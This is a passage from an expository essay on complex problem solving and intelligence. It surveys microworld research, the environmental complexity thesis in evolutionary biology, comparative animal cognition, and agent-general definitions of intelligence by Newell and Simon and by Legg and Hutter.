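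*Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving* reanalyses the forestry data using estimated rather than assumed reliabilities, .69 for complex problem solving and .74 for reasoning. The observed correlation between the two was .42, or .59 when corrected for unreliability.

### The dispute over small systems

In 2012, the OECD's PISA survey of 15-year-olds included interactive problems about simple ticket machines, mobile phones and MP3 players. Several people who had helped found the field thought this was a mistake. Dörner and Funke say these tasks require controlled interaction with a simple situation and have little in common with running a company or a country. They would rather call research on such tasks "dynamic problem solving".

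In *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* (2015), Schoppek and Fischer had already checked MicroDYN against the five attributes. The test has a modest number of variables, and the outputs rarely affect one another. The current items contain no conflicting goals. The share of systems that change by themselves was zero in one early study and 64 and 42 percent in two later ones. The structure is hidden only during exploration, and people see it before they have to control the system.

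In any case, dynamics have little time to matter in four steps. In the example above, if the solver leaves B alone, it grows from 10 to about 14.6 in four steps, whereas it would pass 200 billion in 250 steps.

Funke (2014) argues in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms of causal cognition* that small and large systems need different kinds of thinking. A careful experimenter can work out all the rules of a MicroDYN item in three minutes. Tailorshop has too many variables for that, and each experiment also counts as a month of running the firm. People therefore have to rely on what they already know, such as that higher pay tends to make workers happier or that a "Machine 100" probably makes twice as many shirts as a "Machine 50".

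Dörner and Funke go further and suggest that a problem is simple if varying one thing at a time helps to solve it. This test is useful, but size and time limits can distort its results. Given unlimited time, the strategy would uncover the rules of any system like the one above, even with a thousand inputs. Interaction between inputs is a more basic obstacle. If B's rule also contained the term xy, a solver who changed one input at a time and left the other at zero would never detect it, because the term would always be zero. Dörner and Funke accept that small systems with nonlinear rules can behave in very complex ways, but they object that the tests don't use such systems.

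In *What you see is what you (don't) get*, Greiff and Martin (2014) defend the small systems. They argue that a realistic appearance doesn't show that a test measures anything distinctive. Their main evidence is an earlier study by Süß, in which performance on three large microworlds was moderately correlated. Once Süß controlled for reasoning and relevant knowledge, the correlation was no longer significant. If the large microworlds measured a separate skill at handling complexity, some of the correlation should have remained. Greiff and Martin add that in a scenario with up to a thousand variables, people may have little choice but to guess.

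This is a serious problem for the idea of a separate complex problem-solving ability, but not for a definition of intelligence that doesn't specify where the capacity comes from. The two sides also have different aims, since Greiff and Martin are looking for a trait that a test can isolate, while Funke wants to know what people do when a situation is too big to analyse.

Neither kind of test seems clearly better. MicroDYN fairly reliably measures one part of complex problem solving, which is finding and using simple causal rules. Realistic microworlds cover more of the skill, but their scores are harder to interpret.

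### Transfer from one problem to another

A general capacity should carry over from one complex problem to the next, but the evidence that it does is weak. Süß and Kretzschmar report that students' scores on three realistic microworlds (a power plant, Tailorshop and a high-technology company) correlated only .22 to .38. They don't attribute this to noise alone, because the reliability of each microworld was substantially higher. Much of what made a student good at one microworld therefore seems to have been specific to it.

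Schoppek and Fischer tested transfer more directly in a 2017 experiment that began with 165 students. They compared MicroDYN with a harder task, Dynamis2, in which the solver gives three medicines to control the levels of substances in a patient's blood. The simulation updates every second for 250 seconds, whether or not the solver acts. Some students practised on one task and switched to the other task two days later, while others did the same kind of task both times.

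Practice on MicroDYN improved later scores on Dynamis2 about 40 percent as much as practice on Dynamis2 itself did. The effect was only just significant in a one-sided test, which looked only for improvement. Schoppek and Fischer found no significant transfer from Dynamis2 to MicroDYN, but their sample was too small to rule it out. They suggest that controlling Dynamis2 takes so much attention that people have little left to learn general lessons from it.

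They had expected the benefit to come from learning to vary one thing at a time, but this explained little of it. A better explanation was a related habit they call PULSE, which means changing an input, setting all the inputs back to zero and watching what the system does. Students who had practised on MicroDYN did this about five times on average while exploring Dynamis2, compared with about twice for those who started with Dynamis2. Much of what transferred was therefore probably a specific technique, which is encouraging for teaching but looks more like a useful tool than a general capacity to handle complexity.

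Testing one variable at a time doesn't work in every situation. Schoppek and Fischer note that a pilot in an emergency can't test the controls one by one. Dörner and Funke conclude from the research on training that no strategy works for all kinds of complex problem.

### When labels make a system harder

Small systems do let researchers separate complexity from difficulty by keeping the equations fixed and changing something else. Beckmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people controlled a system with three inputs and three outputs. Some people were given a machine with dials A, B and C, and others a cherry tree with light, water and temperature as inputs and cherries, leaves and beetles as outputs. People learned less about the tree and controlled it worse, although the equations were the same.

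People arrive with beliefs about trees and explore less systematically as a result, which the number of variables can't explain. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a task's circumstances as part of its complexity. From their own experiment with 240 students, they concluded that familiar labels make it more complex to start with an open mind, because the solver has to suppress earlier assumptions. They also found signs that people have more difficulty working systematically when testing beliefs they already hold.

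Knowledge helps people with Tailorshop but hinders them with the cherry tree. This is probably because a realistic simulation mostly behaves as its labels suggest, whereas the designer of an artificial system can connect the labels in almost any way. A person may therefore score low on a complex problem because they reason poorly, lack relevant knowledge or have knowledge that is wrong for that system. Only poor reasoning is clearly a lack of intelligence in the ordinary sense.

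### One capacity or several

CPS and g are not the same thing, because the average correlation between them is too low, even after generous corrections for error. This doesn't show that CPS is a second general ability alongside g, and the evidence for such an ability is poor.

Süß and Kretzschmar describe a statistical model of the study with the three microworlds. It uses intelligence tests to predict the part of performance common to all three. General intelligence has a weight of .54, reasoning .76 and creativity .25. The model treats these factors as independent, so their squared weights can be added, and together they account for about 93 percent of the common part. That leaves almost nothing for a separate CPS ability to explain. General intelligence alone accounts for only 29 percent, and the part of reasoning independent of it accounts for 58 percent.

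Other results suggest that microworlds may capture something intelligence tests miss, but not very much. In Schoppek and Fischer's experiment, scores on MicroDYN and Dynamis2 correlated .42 even after the researchers controlled for reasoning. But they measured reasoning with a single test of visual patterns, and a broader battery might have accounted for some of that correlation. MicroDYN scores also typically explained about 5 percent of the variation in school grades beyond what similarly narrow tests explained, but later studies with broader intelligence tests failed to reproduce this advantage. In a study of police officers that Süß and Kretzschmar cite, two simulations explained 3.9 percent of the differences in job performance beyond what intelligence tests and knowledge of the simulated systems explained. Intelligence by itself explained 7.3 percent.

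The most plausible view is that solving complex problems takes reasoning, relevant knowledge and a stock of strategies, and that people can have one without the others. Schoppek and Fischer (2015) call such a collection a competency and note that its parts needn't correlate. This view fits the definition of general intelligence as a capacity, but it fits less well with using an IQ score to measure that capacity. Reasoning tests measure an important ingredient, but not knowledge of the domain or the self-control that the mayors of Lohhausen needed.

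All of these experiments took place in digital environments, where the town of Lohhausen, the shirts, the forests and the blood values existed only as numbers in a program. Yet the larger microworlds had all five attributes of a complex problem, and people failed in them in ways that psychologists recognise from politics and business. None of the five attributes requires a physical environment, so software can present a complex problem to people or to other software. Researchers have since presented such problems to language models.

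Unlike purely digital systems, the people in these studies had years of experience with towns, shops and employers, and Funke's account of Tailorshop depends on their using it. The simulated worlds were also closed. Lohhausen had more than 2,000 variables, but a participant acting as mayor could encounter only those the programmers had included.

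## Complex environments as a cause of intelligence: evolutionary research, 1855 to 2025

The people who ran Lohhausen and the shirt business relied on abilities they had before they came to the laboratory. According to the origin claim, they had those abilities because their ancestors lived in complex environments.

The idea that complex environments produce intelligence is older than intelligence testing. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote in *Principles of Psychology* (1855) of "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". He thought that everything in nature develops from sameness towards variety, and that more varied surroundings produce more varied organisms. Anil Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* contrasts this with the view of the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey held that organisms don't merely come to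 match their surroundings, as an animal does by growing thicker fur in a cold winter, but intervene in whatever is causing the problem, for example by lighting a fire.

Dewey also held that thinking is useful only in a world that has a balance of the stable and the unstable, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) explains in *Dewey's version*. If nothing ever varied, there would be nothing to work out, but working things out wouldn't help without some regularity.

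### The environmental complexity thesis

Godfrey-Smith's *Naturalism and teleology* (1996), the opening chapter of the same book, condenses the idea into what he calls the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition exists "to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". He uses "cognition" to mean a basic set of capacities that includes perception, memory, decision making and some internal representation of the world. A frog has these to some degree, so the thesis covers far more than general intelligence.

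Here, an environment is complex if it has many different states, and simple if it is "all the same". A shore that is by turns wet, dry, hot and cold is therefore more complex than the deep-sea floor. This definition requires less than the one psychologists use for complex problems, because the variables don't have to affect one another and the goals don't have to conflict.

Godfrey-Smith uses "function" to mean the effect that explains why a thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The thesis is therefore a historical claim about what natural selection favoured, not a definition of cognition. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book, the thesis also doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the mental "tool kit" works.

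Godfrey-Smith claims only that complexity is necessary for cognition to evolve, not that it is enough. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith adds two requirements. The environment must vary in ways that affect the organism's well-being, and those distant conditions must have a stable relation to something the organism can detect. Suppose that some berries in a wood are poisonous. If the poisonous ones are always red, an animal benefits from seeing colour and remembering what happened last time. If colour, smell and taste are unrelated to the poison, the berries vary just as much, but a better brain doesn't help.

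The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already put part of this into mathematical form in 1956. His law of requisite variety concerns an agent that has to keep something steady, such as its body temperature, despite outside disturbances. Suppose there are six kinds of disturbance, the agent has two responses, and under either response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Any one outcome can then follow from at most two of the disturbances, so the agent can't get the number of outcomes below three without more responses. Seth cites simulations by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau in which agents evolved on a grid with food spread in different patterns. The variety of the successful agents' responses came close to the information content of their environment.

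Varied behaviour doesn't always require a complex mind, however. Seth recalls Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, which turns away from clumps of sand on either side. Its path looks intricate because the beach is. Seth's main criticism of Godfrey-Smith is that the word "cognition" covers both the behaviour and the mechanism behind it. Selection for coping with variety acts on behaviour, and a simple mechanism is sometimes enough to produce that behaviour.

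### When flexible behaviour pays

An animal receives imperfect information about its surroundings. In *Adaptive plasticity*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) uses a small model to outline when the animal should act on that information and when it should behave the same way regardless.

Suppose that the environment has two states and that each calls for a different behaviour. The right behaviour earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The commoner state occurs with probability p. A rigid animal always does what suits the commoner state, so on average it earns p. A flexible animal follows a cue that is right with probability r in either state, and it pays a cost c for its sense organs and nerves. It earns r − c. Flexibility therefore wins when

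r − c > p

With r = .8 and c = .1, the flexible animal earns .7. The rigid animal earns .6 when p = .6 and .9 when p = .9, so the flexible animal does better in the first case and worse in the second. The cue is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second the environment varies too little to make the cue worth using.

This environment is most varied when its two states are equally common. If the cue is then no better than a coin toss, both animals are right half the time, but the flexible one still has to maintain its nerves. Variety therefore favors flexibility only when there are usable cues. The silent lock with twenty switches has about a million states but gives no clues, so it does not favor flexibility either.

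Real errors are rarely equally costly. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), analyse a more general model, which they describe in terms of a jellyfish that can flee from predators. Let p now be the chance that a predator is present, B the benefit of not fleeing when there is none, and D the damage from failing to flee when there is one. The alternative to using cues is to flee all the time. Using them pays when

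B × (chance of staying put when it is safe) × (1 − p) − D × (chance of missing a predator) × p > cost

If B and D are both 1 and the cue is right with probability r, the left side is r(1 − p) − (1 − r)p, which simplifies to r − p. This gives the earlier condition.

The general version shows how an animal can benefit even from poor senses. Suppose a predator is present 10 percent of the time, B is 1, D is 50, and the cost is .1. An animal whose cue is right 80 percent of the time gains .9 × .8 = .72 from staying put when it is safe and loses 50 × .1 × .2 = 1 from missed predators, so it would do better to flee constantly. But with the same senses, it could flee at much weaker hints of a predator. If it then misses only 2 percent of predators and stays put on 35 percent of safe occasions, it gains .315 and loses .1. The difference, .215, is more than the cost. Turner and colleagues conclude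 that this kind of bias lets cognition begin with sensors that would otherwise be too unreliable.

They call an environment complex when both kinds of error matter about equally and regular when one matters much more. Complexity makes it easier for cognition to start evolving, but its later effect depends on how good the animals' senses already are. If predators become deadlier, for example, the environment becomes more regular. In the model, animals whose senses are still poor then lose their cognition and return to a fixed defence, while animals that already make few errors evolve better senses.

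### How intelligence and complexity can increase each other

In the model, the environment stays fixed while the animal adapts. Grisogono drops this assumption because much of an animal's environment consists of other animals. A fox that learns to watch burrows makes life more complex for rabbits, and rabbits that learn to use a second exit make it more complex for foxes. Members of the same species also make life more complex for each other. Animals can cooperate on problems too complex for one of them, but they have to maintain their relationships and watch for cheats, which is also a complex problem.

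Grisogono thinks that intelligence and complexity keep raising each other as long as evolution can produce further improvements in sensing and processing, and selection is strong enough to drive them. If either condition fails, the process levels off. The first fails if no small change to an eye would make it sharper, and the second if a sharper eye's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. In the simple model, raising r from .8 to .9 adds .1 to the payoff, so it isn't worthwhile if it also subtracts .12.

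Under the simple model, an arms race need not make both sides cleverer. Suppose that foxes become so unpredictable that the rabbits' cue is right only 65 percent of the time. At p = .6 and c = .1, a flexible rabbit now earns .55 and a rigid one .6, so selection favours rabbits that ignore the cue.

Grisogono believes the process has gone so far in humans that our successes have created a network of global problems that unaided human intelligence can no longer manage.

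### Evidence from bacteria, carnivores and tests of self-control

To test whether complex environments cause intelligence to evolve, biologists need to measure both the complexity of an environment and the cognition of the species in it. They mostly rely on indirect measures of both.

Bacteria provide the simplest case. They detect changes in their surroundings with signalling proteins. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (Lyon, 2017) says microbiologists already accept that the number of these proteins in a genome indicates how complex the species' ecology is. The thesis predicts this relationship, but the protein count can be evidence that complexity produces the proteins only if biologists assess the habitat's complexity separately, just as Gottfredson needed descriptions of jobs that didn't depend on test scores. Lyon adds that a large number of proteins isn't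 always a reliable sign of complex behaviour. She proposes a procedure for using genomes to identify species that are likely to behave in complex ways in complex niches, which would give microbiologists predictions to check.

In a well-known test of larger animals, researchers gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a steel-mesh puzzle box, scaled to the animal's size, with food inside. Forty-nine of them opened it, including nine of the 13 bears and none of the five mongooses. Successful animals got faster with practice, so they were probably learning how the box worked and not just using force. Species with large brains for their body size did better, but species that live in large groups did not.

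The result for groups may not hold within every family. *Big Cat Coalitions* (2016) cites a similar experiment in which lions did better than leopards and tigers, which the experimenters attributed to the lions' social life. The carnivore test links brains with problem solving but links neither with a complex habitat, so it supports only part of the origin claim. It also used a single kind of box and, on average, fewer than four animals per species.

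The largest comparison of this type concerns self-control. As *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes it, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched someone move it, and failed if it searched the old place. In the other, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then was given a transparent one, and failed if it reached straight for the visible food. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' success, and group size was not a strong predictor. MacLean and colleagues also linked self-control to the breadth of a species' diet, which matters more for the thesis because an animal that eats many kinds of food has to deal with more kinds of object.

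Later results make the connection with brain size look much weaker. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* (2017) reports that guppies do about as well as many larger animals, although a guppy's brain is more than 100 times smaller than the smallest in MacLean's comparison. Not all small-brained animals do well, however. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (2025) reports poor scores in those animals. The measure itself is also a problem, because according to *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* (2017), a dog that does well on one test of self-control doesn't necessarily do well on another. A test with a transparent cylinder may therefore reveal little about self-control in general, let alone intelligence.

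The environment's role in the evolution of self-control is also unclear. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (2021) found that species differed greatly in how long they would wait for a better reward, but feeding habits couldn't fully explain the differences. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025), a review, concludes that we know little about what selects for this kind of control.

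*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024), a study of songbirds, comes closer to testing the ability to solve new problems. It compared species' performance in captivity with published reports of new behaviour in nature. Species that invent new feeding techniques did better, as did species with larger brains, but species that only try new kinds of food did not. This suggests that the variety in an animal's diet matters less than the skill needed to get the food, which is a reason not to define complexity as variety alone.

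### Diet or company: the dispute over primate brains

Primates have unusually large brains, and biologists have long disagreed about whether finding food or living in groups explains them. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is associated with learning and information processing. Dunbar's finding became the main evidence for the social brain hypothesis.

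In 2017, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham found the opposite in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They used more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). After allowing for body size and how closely the species are related, they found that fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Group size, social system and mating system did not explain the differences.

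DeCasien's own account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, gives two reasons why fruit might matter. Fruit is patchy in space and time and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought. It is also richer food, which helps an animal sustain a large brain. Only the first reason supports the environmental complexity thesis. In the simple model, a demanding diet makes flexibility more useful, while a rich diet makes it easier to sustain. A correlation between eating fruit and brain size can't distinguish between these two effects.

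The result is also less secure than its sample size suggests. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, analysed primate brain size using all 63 combinations of six common predictors, and the choice of predictors fundamentally changed the conclusion about what drives brain evolution. This is partly because body size already explains most of the variation, leaving little for these predictors to explain, and partly because the predictors correlate with each other. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022) found that brains became relatively smaller when a lineage moved from fruit to leaves and relatively larger when its social system became more complex. It attributes some of the disagreement between studies to differences in the species they include.

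The two explanations are less separate than this debate implies. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) points out that a large group faces more competition and so has to travel further for food, which makes group size partly a measure of ecological demands. Godfrey-Smith's thesis fits either explanation, because rivals and allies are as much a part of an animal's environment as fruit trees are. This makes the thesis compatible with nearly all the evidence, so the evidence does little to test it. Evidence against it would be a lineage whose cognition grew while its environment, including its social life, stayed simple.

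### Models of the growth of the human brain

Brain size in the human lineage tripled over about four million years. This happened only once and can't be repeated, and correlations are a poor guide to its cause. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, compared fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past climates. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, while other features of the environment predicted brain size. But González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, warn that the causation behind such a correlation may run the other way, since brains that grew for some other reason could have allowed people to survive in more variable places.

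They recommend building models that produce brain and body sizes in kilograms and comparing these with the fossils. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model in which each female divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes about 313 megajoules a year, roughly ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. The brain acquires and stores skills, which she uses to obtain energy by finding food alone, finding food with a partner, competing with another individual, or competing alongside a partner against another pair.

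González-Forero reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing only the mix of these challenges, how quickly the benefits of learning diminish, and how partners' skills combine. In the model, human-sized brains evolved when females faced many challenges from the environment alone and when further learning remained beneficial. The model doesn't explicitly include culture, but culture could plausibly keep learning beneficial, because a skilled person can go on learning from what others have accumulated. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) also models brain growth and treats culture as the main cause.

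Social life did less to enlarge brains in the model than many theories predict. Cooperation favoured smaller brains, since individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition set off arms races like those Grisogono describes, but they didn't lead to stable human-sized brains and bodies, because such brains used too much energy. The model therefore supports the idea that a difficult environment enlarges brains, but it offers much less evidence that escalation between clever rivals explains the size of human brains.

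Selection in the model acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and not on brain size. The brain grows because its size is genetically correlated with the number of follicles, and a difficult environment and continued learning produce this correlation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe the human brain's size as a by-product. If they are right, the environment could be a cause of our large brains even though their function, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, is not to deal with it.

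This conclusion depends on what counts as direct selection. In the model, a larger brain supports more skill, skill brings in energy, and energy builds follicles. A defender of the thesis could say that this is how a large brain makes up for the energy it uses, and that the thesis never required brains to raise fertility more directly. The model is also simplified to include only females, who reproduce by cloning and have the same chance of survival at every age.

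### Crows, octopuses and the number of times it happened

Human evolution alone is weak evidence that complex environments tend to produce intelligence, because only an intelligent species could ask whether they do. Lineages that evolved problem solving independently provide better evidence.

Crows and apes share only a distant common ancestor, and their brains are very different. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds match great apes on a test of holding back a movement, despite having much smaller brains. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* offers an explanation, which is that the birds have about as many neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals, as primates with much larger brains. So brain volume was perhaps the wrong measure in many of the comparisons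 above, at least across groups as different as birds and primates.

Octopuses are far more distant relatives. They are molluscs, whose ancestors split from those of vertebrates very early in animal evolution, and they can learn to open jars for food. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) uses a survey of learning in invertebrates to examine how often such abilities arose. Learning that one event predicts another is very widespread, and even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it. Learning from the rewards of one's own actions is patchier. Researchers have reported it in bees, crabs and some molluscs, but not in spiders or worms. Godfrey-Smith concludes that it probably evolved several times, but accepts that some gaps may only reflect a lack of suitable experiments.

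Most octopuses live alone, so it is hard to explain all advanced problem solving by social life. A varied life of hunting and hiding is a more natural explanation, but one group of animals isn't enough to establish it. Because advanced problem solving evolved separately in animals with different brains, it doesn't require one particular brain design. But all the known cases are animals, so they can't show whether it requires a nervous system or a living body.

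### Objections about function and the first nervous systems

Several philosophers wrote commentaries on Godfrey-Smith's book, including Kim Sterelny, Karen Neander and Elliott Sober, who titled his *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?* (1997). The book had distinguished externalist explanations, which explain what is inside an organism by what is outside it, from internalist ones, which explain it by other things inside, and had classed the thesis as externalist. Twenty years later, in *Complexity revisited*, Godfrey-Smith calls this a mistake and connects the point with Sterelny's review. He still thinks the thesis has value, but no longer as a contribution to the dispute between externalism and internalism.

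Neander's commentary was about the function of cognition. It is hard to claim that cognition has a single function, because cognition isn't a single organ. A jay's memory helps it find buried acorns, and a bat's hearing helps it catch frogs. "Dealing with environmental complexity" might be only a heading for a long list of such jobs, but it does exclude traits like thick fur and poison, which help animals survive without matching behaviour to circumstances. It also suggests when cognition should disappear. Turner and colleagues note that animals in permanently dark caves often lose their sight, as one would expect where light no longer carries information.

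Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, object to the thesis as an explanation of how animal cognition began. To act on objects larger than a cell, an animal first needs a body whose many cells move together. For example, a soft animal that squirts out water has to contract much of its body while controlling the opening. They argue that the first nervous systems evolved to coordinate contractions like these. They also argue that the ability to sense large objects came from the same tissue, because cells that pull on one another also register when something presses on the body.

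Living sponges and jellyfish illustrate the step. Sponges have contracting tissue but no nerves, and a signal can take half an hour to an hour to cross the animal. Jellyfish have nerves and muscle, and can swim, feed and escape with quick, coordinated movements. Keijzer and Arnellos suggest that the early environment may have been fairly uniform, with pieces of food lying around, in which case the complexity that mattered was inside the animal.

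This would be a counterexample to the claim that environmental complexity is necessary, at least if coordinating a body counts as cognition. Keijzer and Arnellos mention two possible replies: that their account is still preliminary, and that eating large pieces of food might turn out to be a complex environmental challenge. A defender could also say that a cell's environment includes the cells around it, but then anything outside any part of an organism would count as environment, and the thesis would lose most of its content. It seems better to accept that the thesis may not explain the first nervous systems. It could still explain much of their later evolution, after animals had begun to hunt and avoid one another.

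### Organisms that make their own environments

The thesis treats the environment as the cause and the organism as the effect, but organisms also shape their environments. A beaver, for example, builds a dam and then has to live with the pond it creates. Godfrey-Smith accepts such cases, and they fit easily into Grisogono's account, where each species is part of the environment that the others have to cope with.

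Cases are harder when an organism changes what matters to it without changing its surroundings. Godfrey-Smith's example is an organism that evolves a way to neutralise a poison. The chemical is unchanged, but the organism no longer has to track it. Size has a similar effect, since a field that has one temperature for a cow has many for an ant. So nobody can say how complex an environment is for an organism without knowing something about the organism.

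Computer simulations show the same dependence. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments* (2014), simulated creatures evolved to tell falling blocks apart. A creature with two sensors could do this from what it sensed at a single moment. When the researchers disabled one sensor, the creature had to remember a sequence of readings, so the same environment posed a more complex problem.

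According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith answers by conceding that the organism helps determine which patterns in the environment are relevant to it, but betting that those patterns then explain other things about it. For example, its senses make flickering light relevant, and the pattern of flickering then explains its memory. Seth replies that in many creatures the part that makes something relevant can't be cleanly separated from the part that responds to it. This criticism is fair, but it only limits how much the environment explains. The simulated creatures needed memory because of the order in which the blocks' positions reached them, and that order came partly from their environment.

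### Specialisation as the cheaper answer

Most organisms have dealt with complex environments without becoming very intelligent. Grisogono mentions the usual alternative, finding a less complex niche. A caterpillar that eats one kind of leaf doesn't need to learn about food. Turner and colleagues give the example of poison, which protects an animal whether or not it notices a predator. Animals that rely on either strategy miss some opportunities, but they use less energy on sense organs and nerves. A blowfly's retina uses 8 percent of the fly's energy.

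In the simple model, specialising raises p. A generalist that meets two kinds of food equally often has p = .5, and with r = .8 and c = .1 it should be flexible. If it moves to a place where one kind makes up 90 percent of the food, it should stop telling the two kinds apart and treat all food as the common kind, which earns it .9 instead of .7. Moving is usually better if the niche exists, is large enough and isn't already full of competitors.

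The objection doesn't refute the thesis, which holds that complexity is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. It does weaken any inference from a complex environment to intelligent inhabitants. Monkeys, caterpillars and bacteria all live in the same rainforest. The monkeys' intelligence therefore evolved in response to only the part of the forest's complexity that they couldn't avoid, could detect and had the resources to learn about.

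## Definitions written for any agent, 1976 to 2025

Research on evolution can show how animals became intelligent, but not whether anything other than an animal could be. Computer scientists instead asked what any system would need to act intelligently. In 1976, almost twenty years after their General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

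Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can combine with others into larger patterns called expressions. A physical symbol system stores expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and delete them. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, such as a step in a calculation, and the system can then carry out that process. They use "general intelligent action" to mean action of the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can do what suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

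This description doesn't specify what symbols are made of. Voltages, ink marks and the firing of neurons could all serve as symbols if they last long enough and something can operate on them. A physical symbol system is also a universal machine, a computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. So if the brain is a symbol system, a large enough computer could run the same processes.

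"Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence, which contradicts the claim that only living things can have it. "Necessary" means that every generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. This restricts how such a system works, but not its material or ancestry. Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove either part of the hypothesis by logic alone, and in 1976 they could point to only a few programs that solved problems at an expert's level.

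Newell and Simon also said that intelligence prevents search from exploding. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board, and a solver who notices the colours hardly has to search. Newell and Simon count something as a problem only if it would take a lot of search without intelligence and its solutions follow some pattern that the solver can detect and use. The second condition excludes the silent lock with twenty switches, which Grisogono's test allowed.

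### Neural networks and the dictionary problem

Language models are the main evidence against the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for general intelligence. They represent information as vectors, or long lists of numbers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nothing in their design explicitly encourages them to manipulate symbols. Yet even the early model GPT-3 could solve school mathematics problems in written steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that such networks now do much of what psychologists once took as proof of symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences produced by the older model GPT-2 had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data.

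A defender could say that the networks have built symbol systems inside themselves. Griffiths and colleagues leave this open and suspect that the networks fall somewhere between a symbol system and something wholly different. A weaker defence is that the networks run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems. Weather forecasts run on them too, but that doesn't mean the weather works by symbols. If symbol systems aren't necessary for intelligence, then more kinds of system could be intelligent than Newell and Simon thought, which doesn't help the case for excluding machines.

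The older objection is to the word "sufficient". As Bakshi recounts, Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that a system whose symbols connect only to other symbols is like a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every unknown word leads to more unknown words. Newell and Simon's definition of designation partly answers this argument, because it requires access to the object itself. But the early programs they took as their model mostly lacked access to objects outside the computer, since most of their symbols designated other structures in its memory. A robot could have that access if its symbol for a cup helps it pick up the cup.

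### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence without reference to a system's internal workings. They start from ten definitions of human intelligence and draw from them a common core: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Bingham's definition is one of the ten, but Legg and Hutter do not keep his word "organism".

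In their framework, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one, which is right half the time. If the coins land heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in 32 percent, so an agent that learns from the results to guess two will be right twice as often as one that keeps guessing one.

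The measure adds up the agent's performance over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score, which they call universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

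There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer the simplest guess to score higher on average.

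Suppose there are only three environments, with K = 2, 5 and 10. Their weights are .25, .03125 and about .001. Agent A earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, so it scores .25. Agent B earns the full reward in the two more complex environments and nothing in the simplest, so it scores about .032, roughly an eighth of A's score.

### Whether simple environments should count for more

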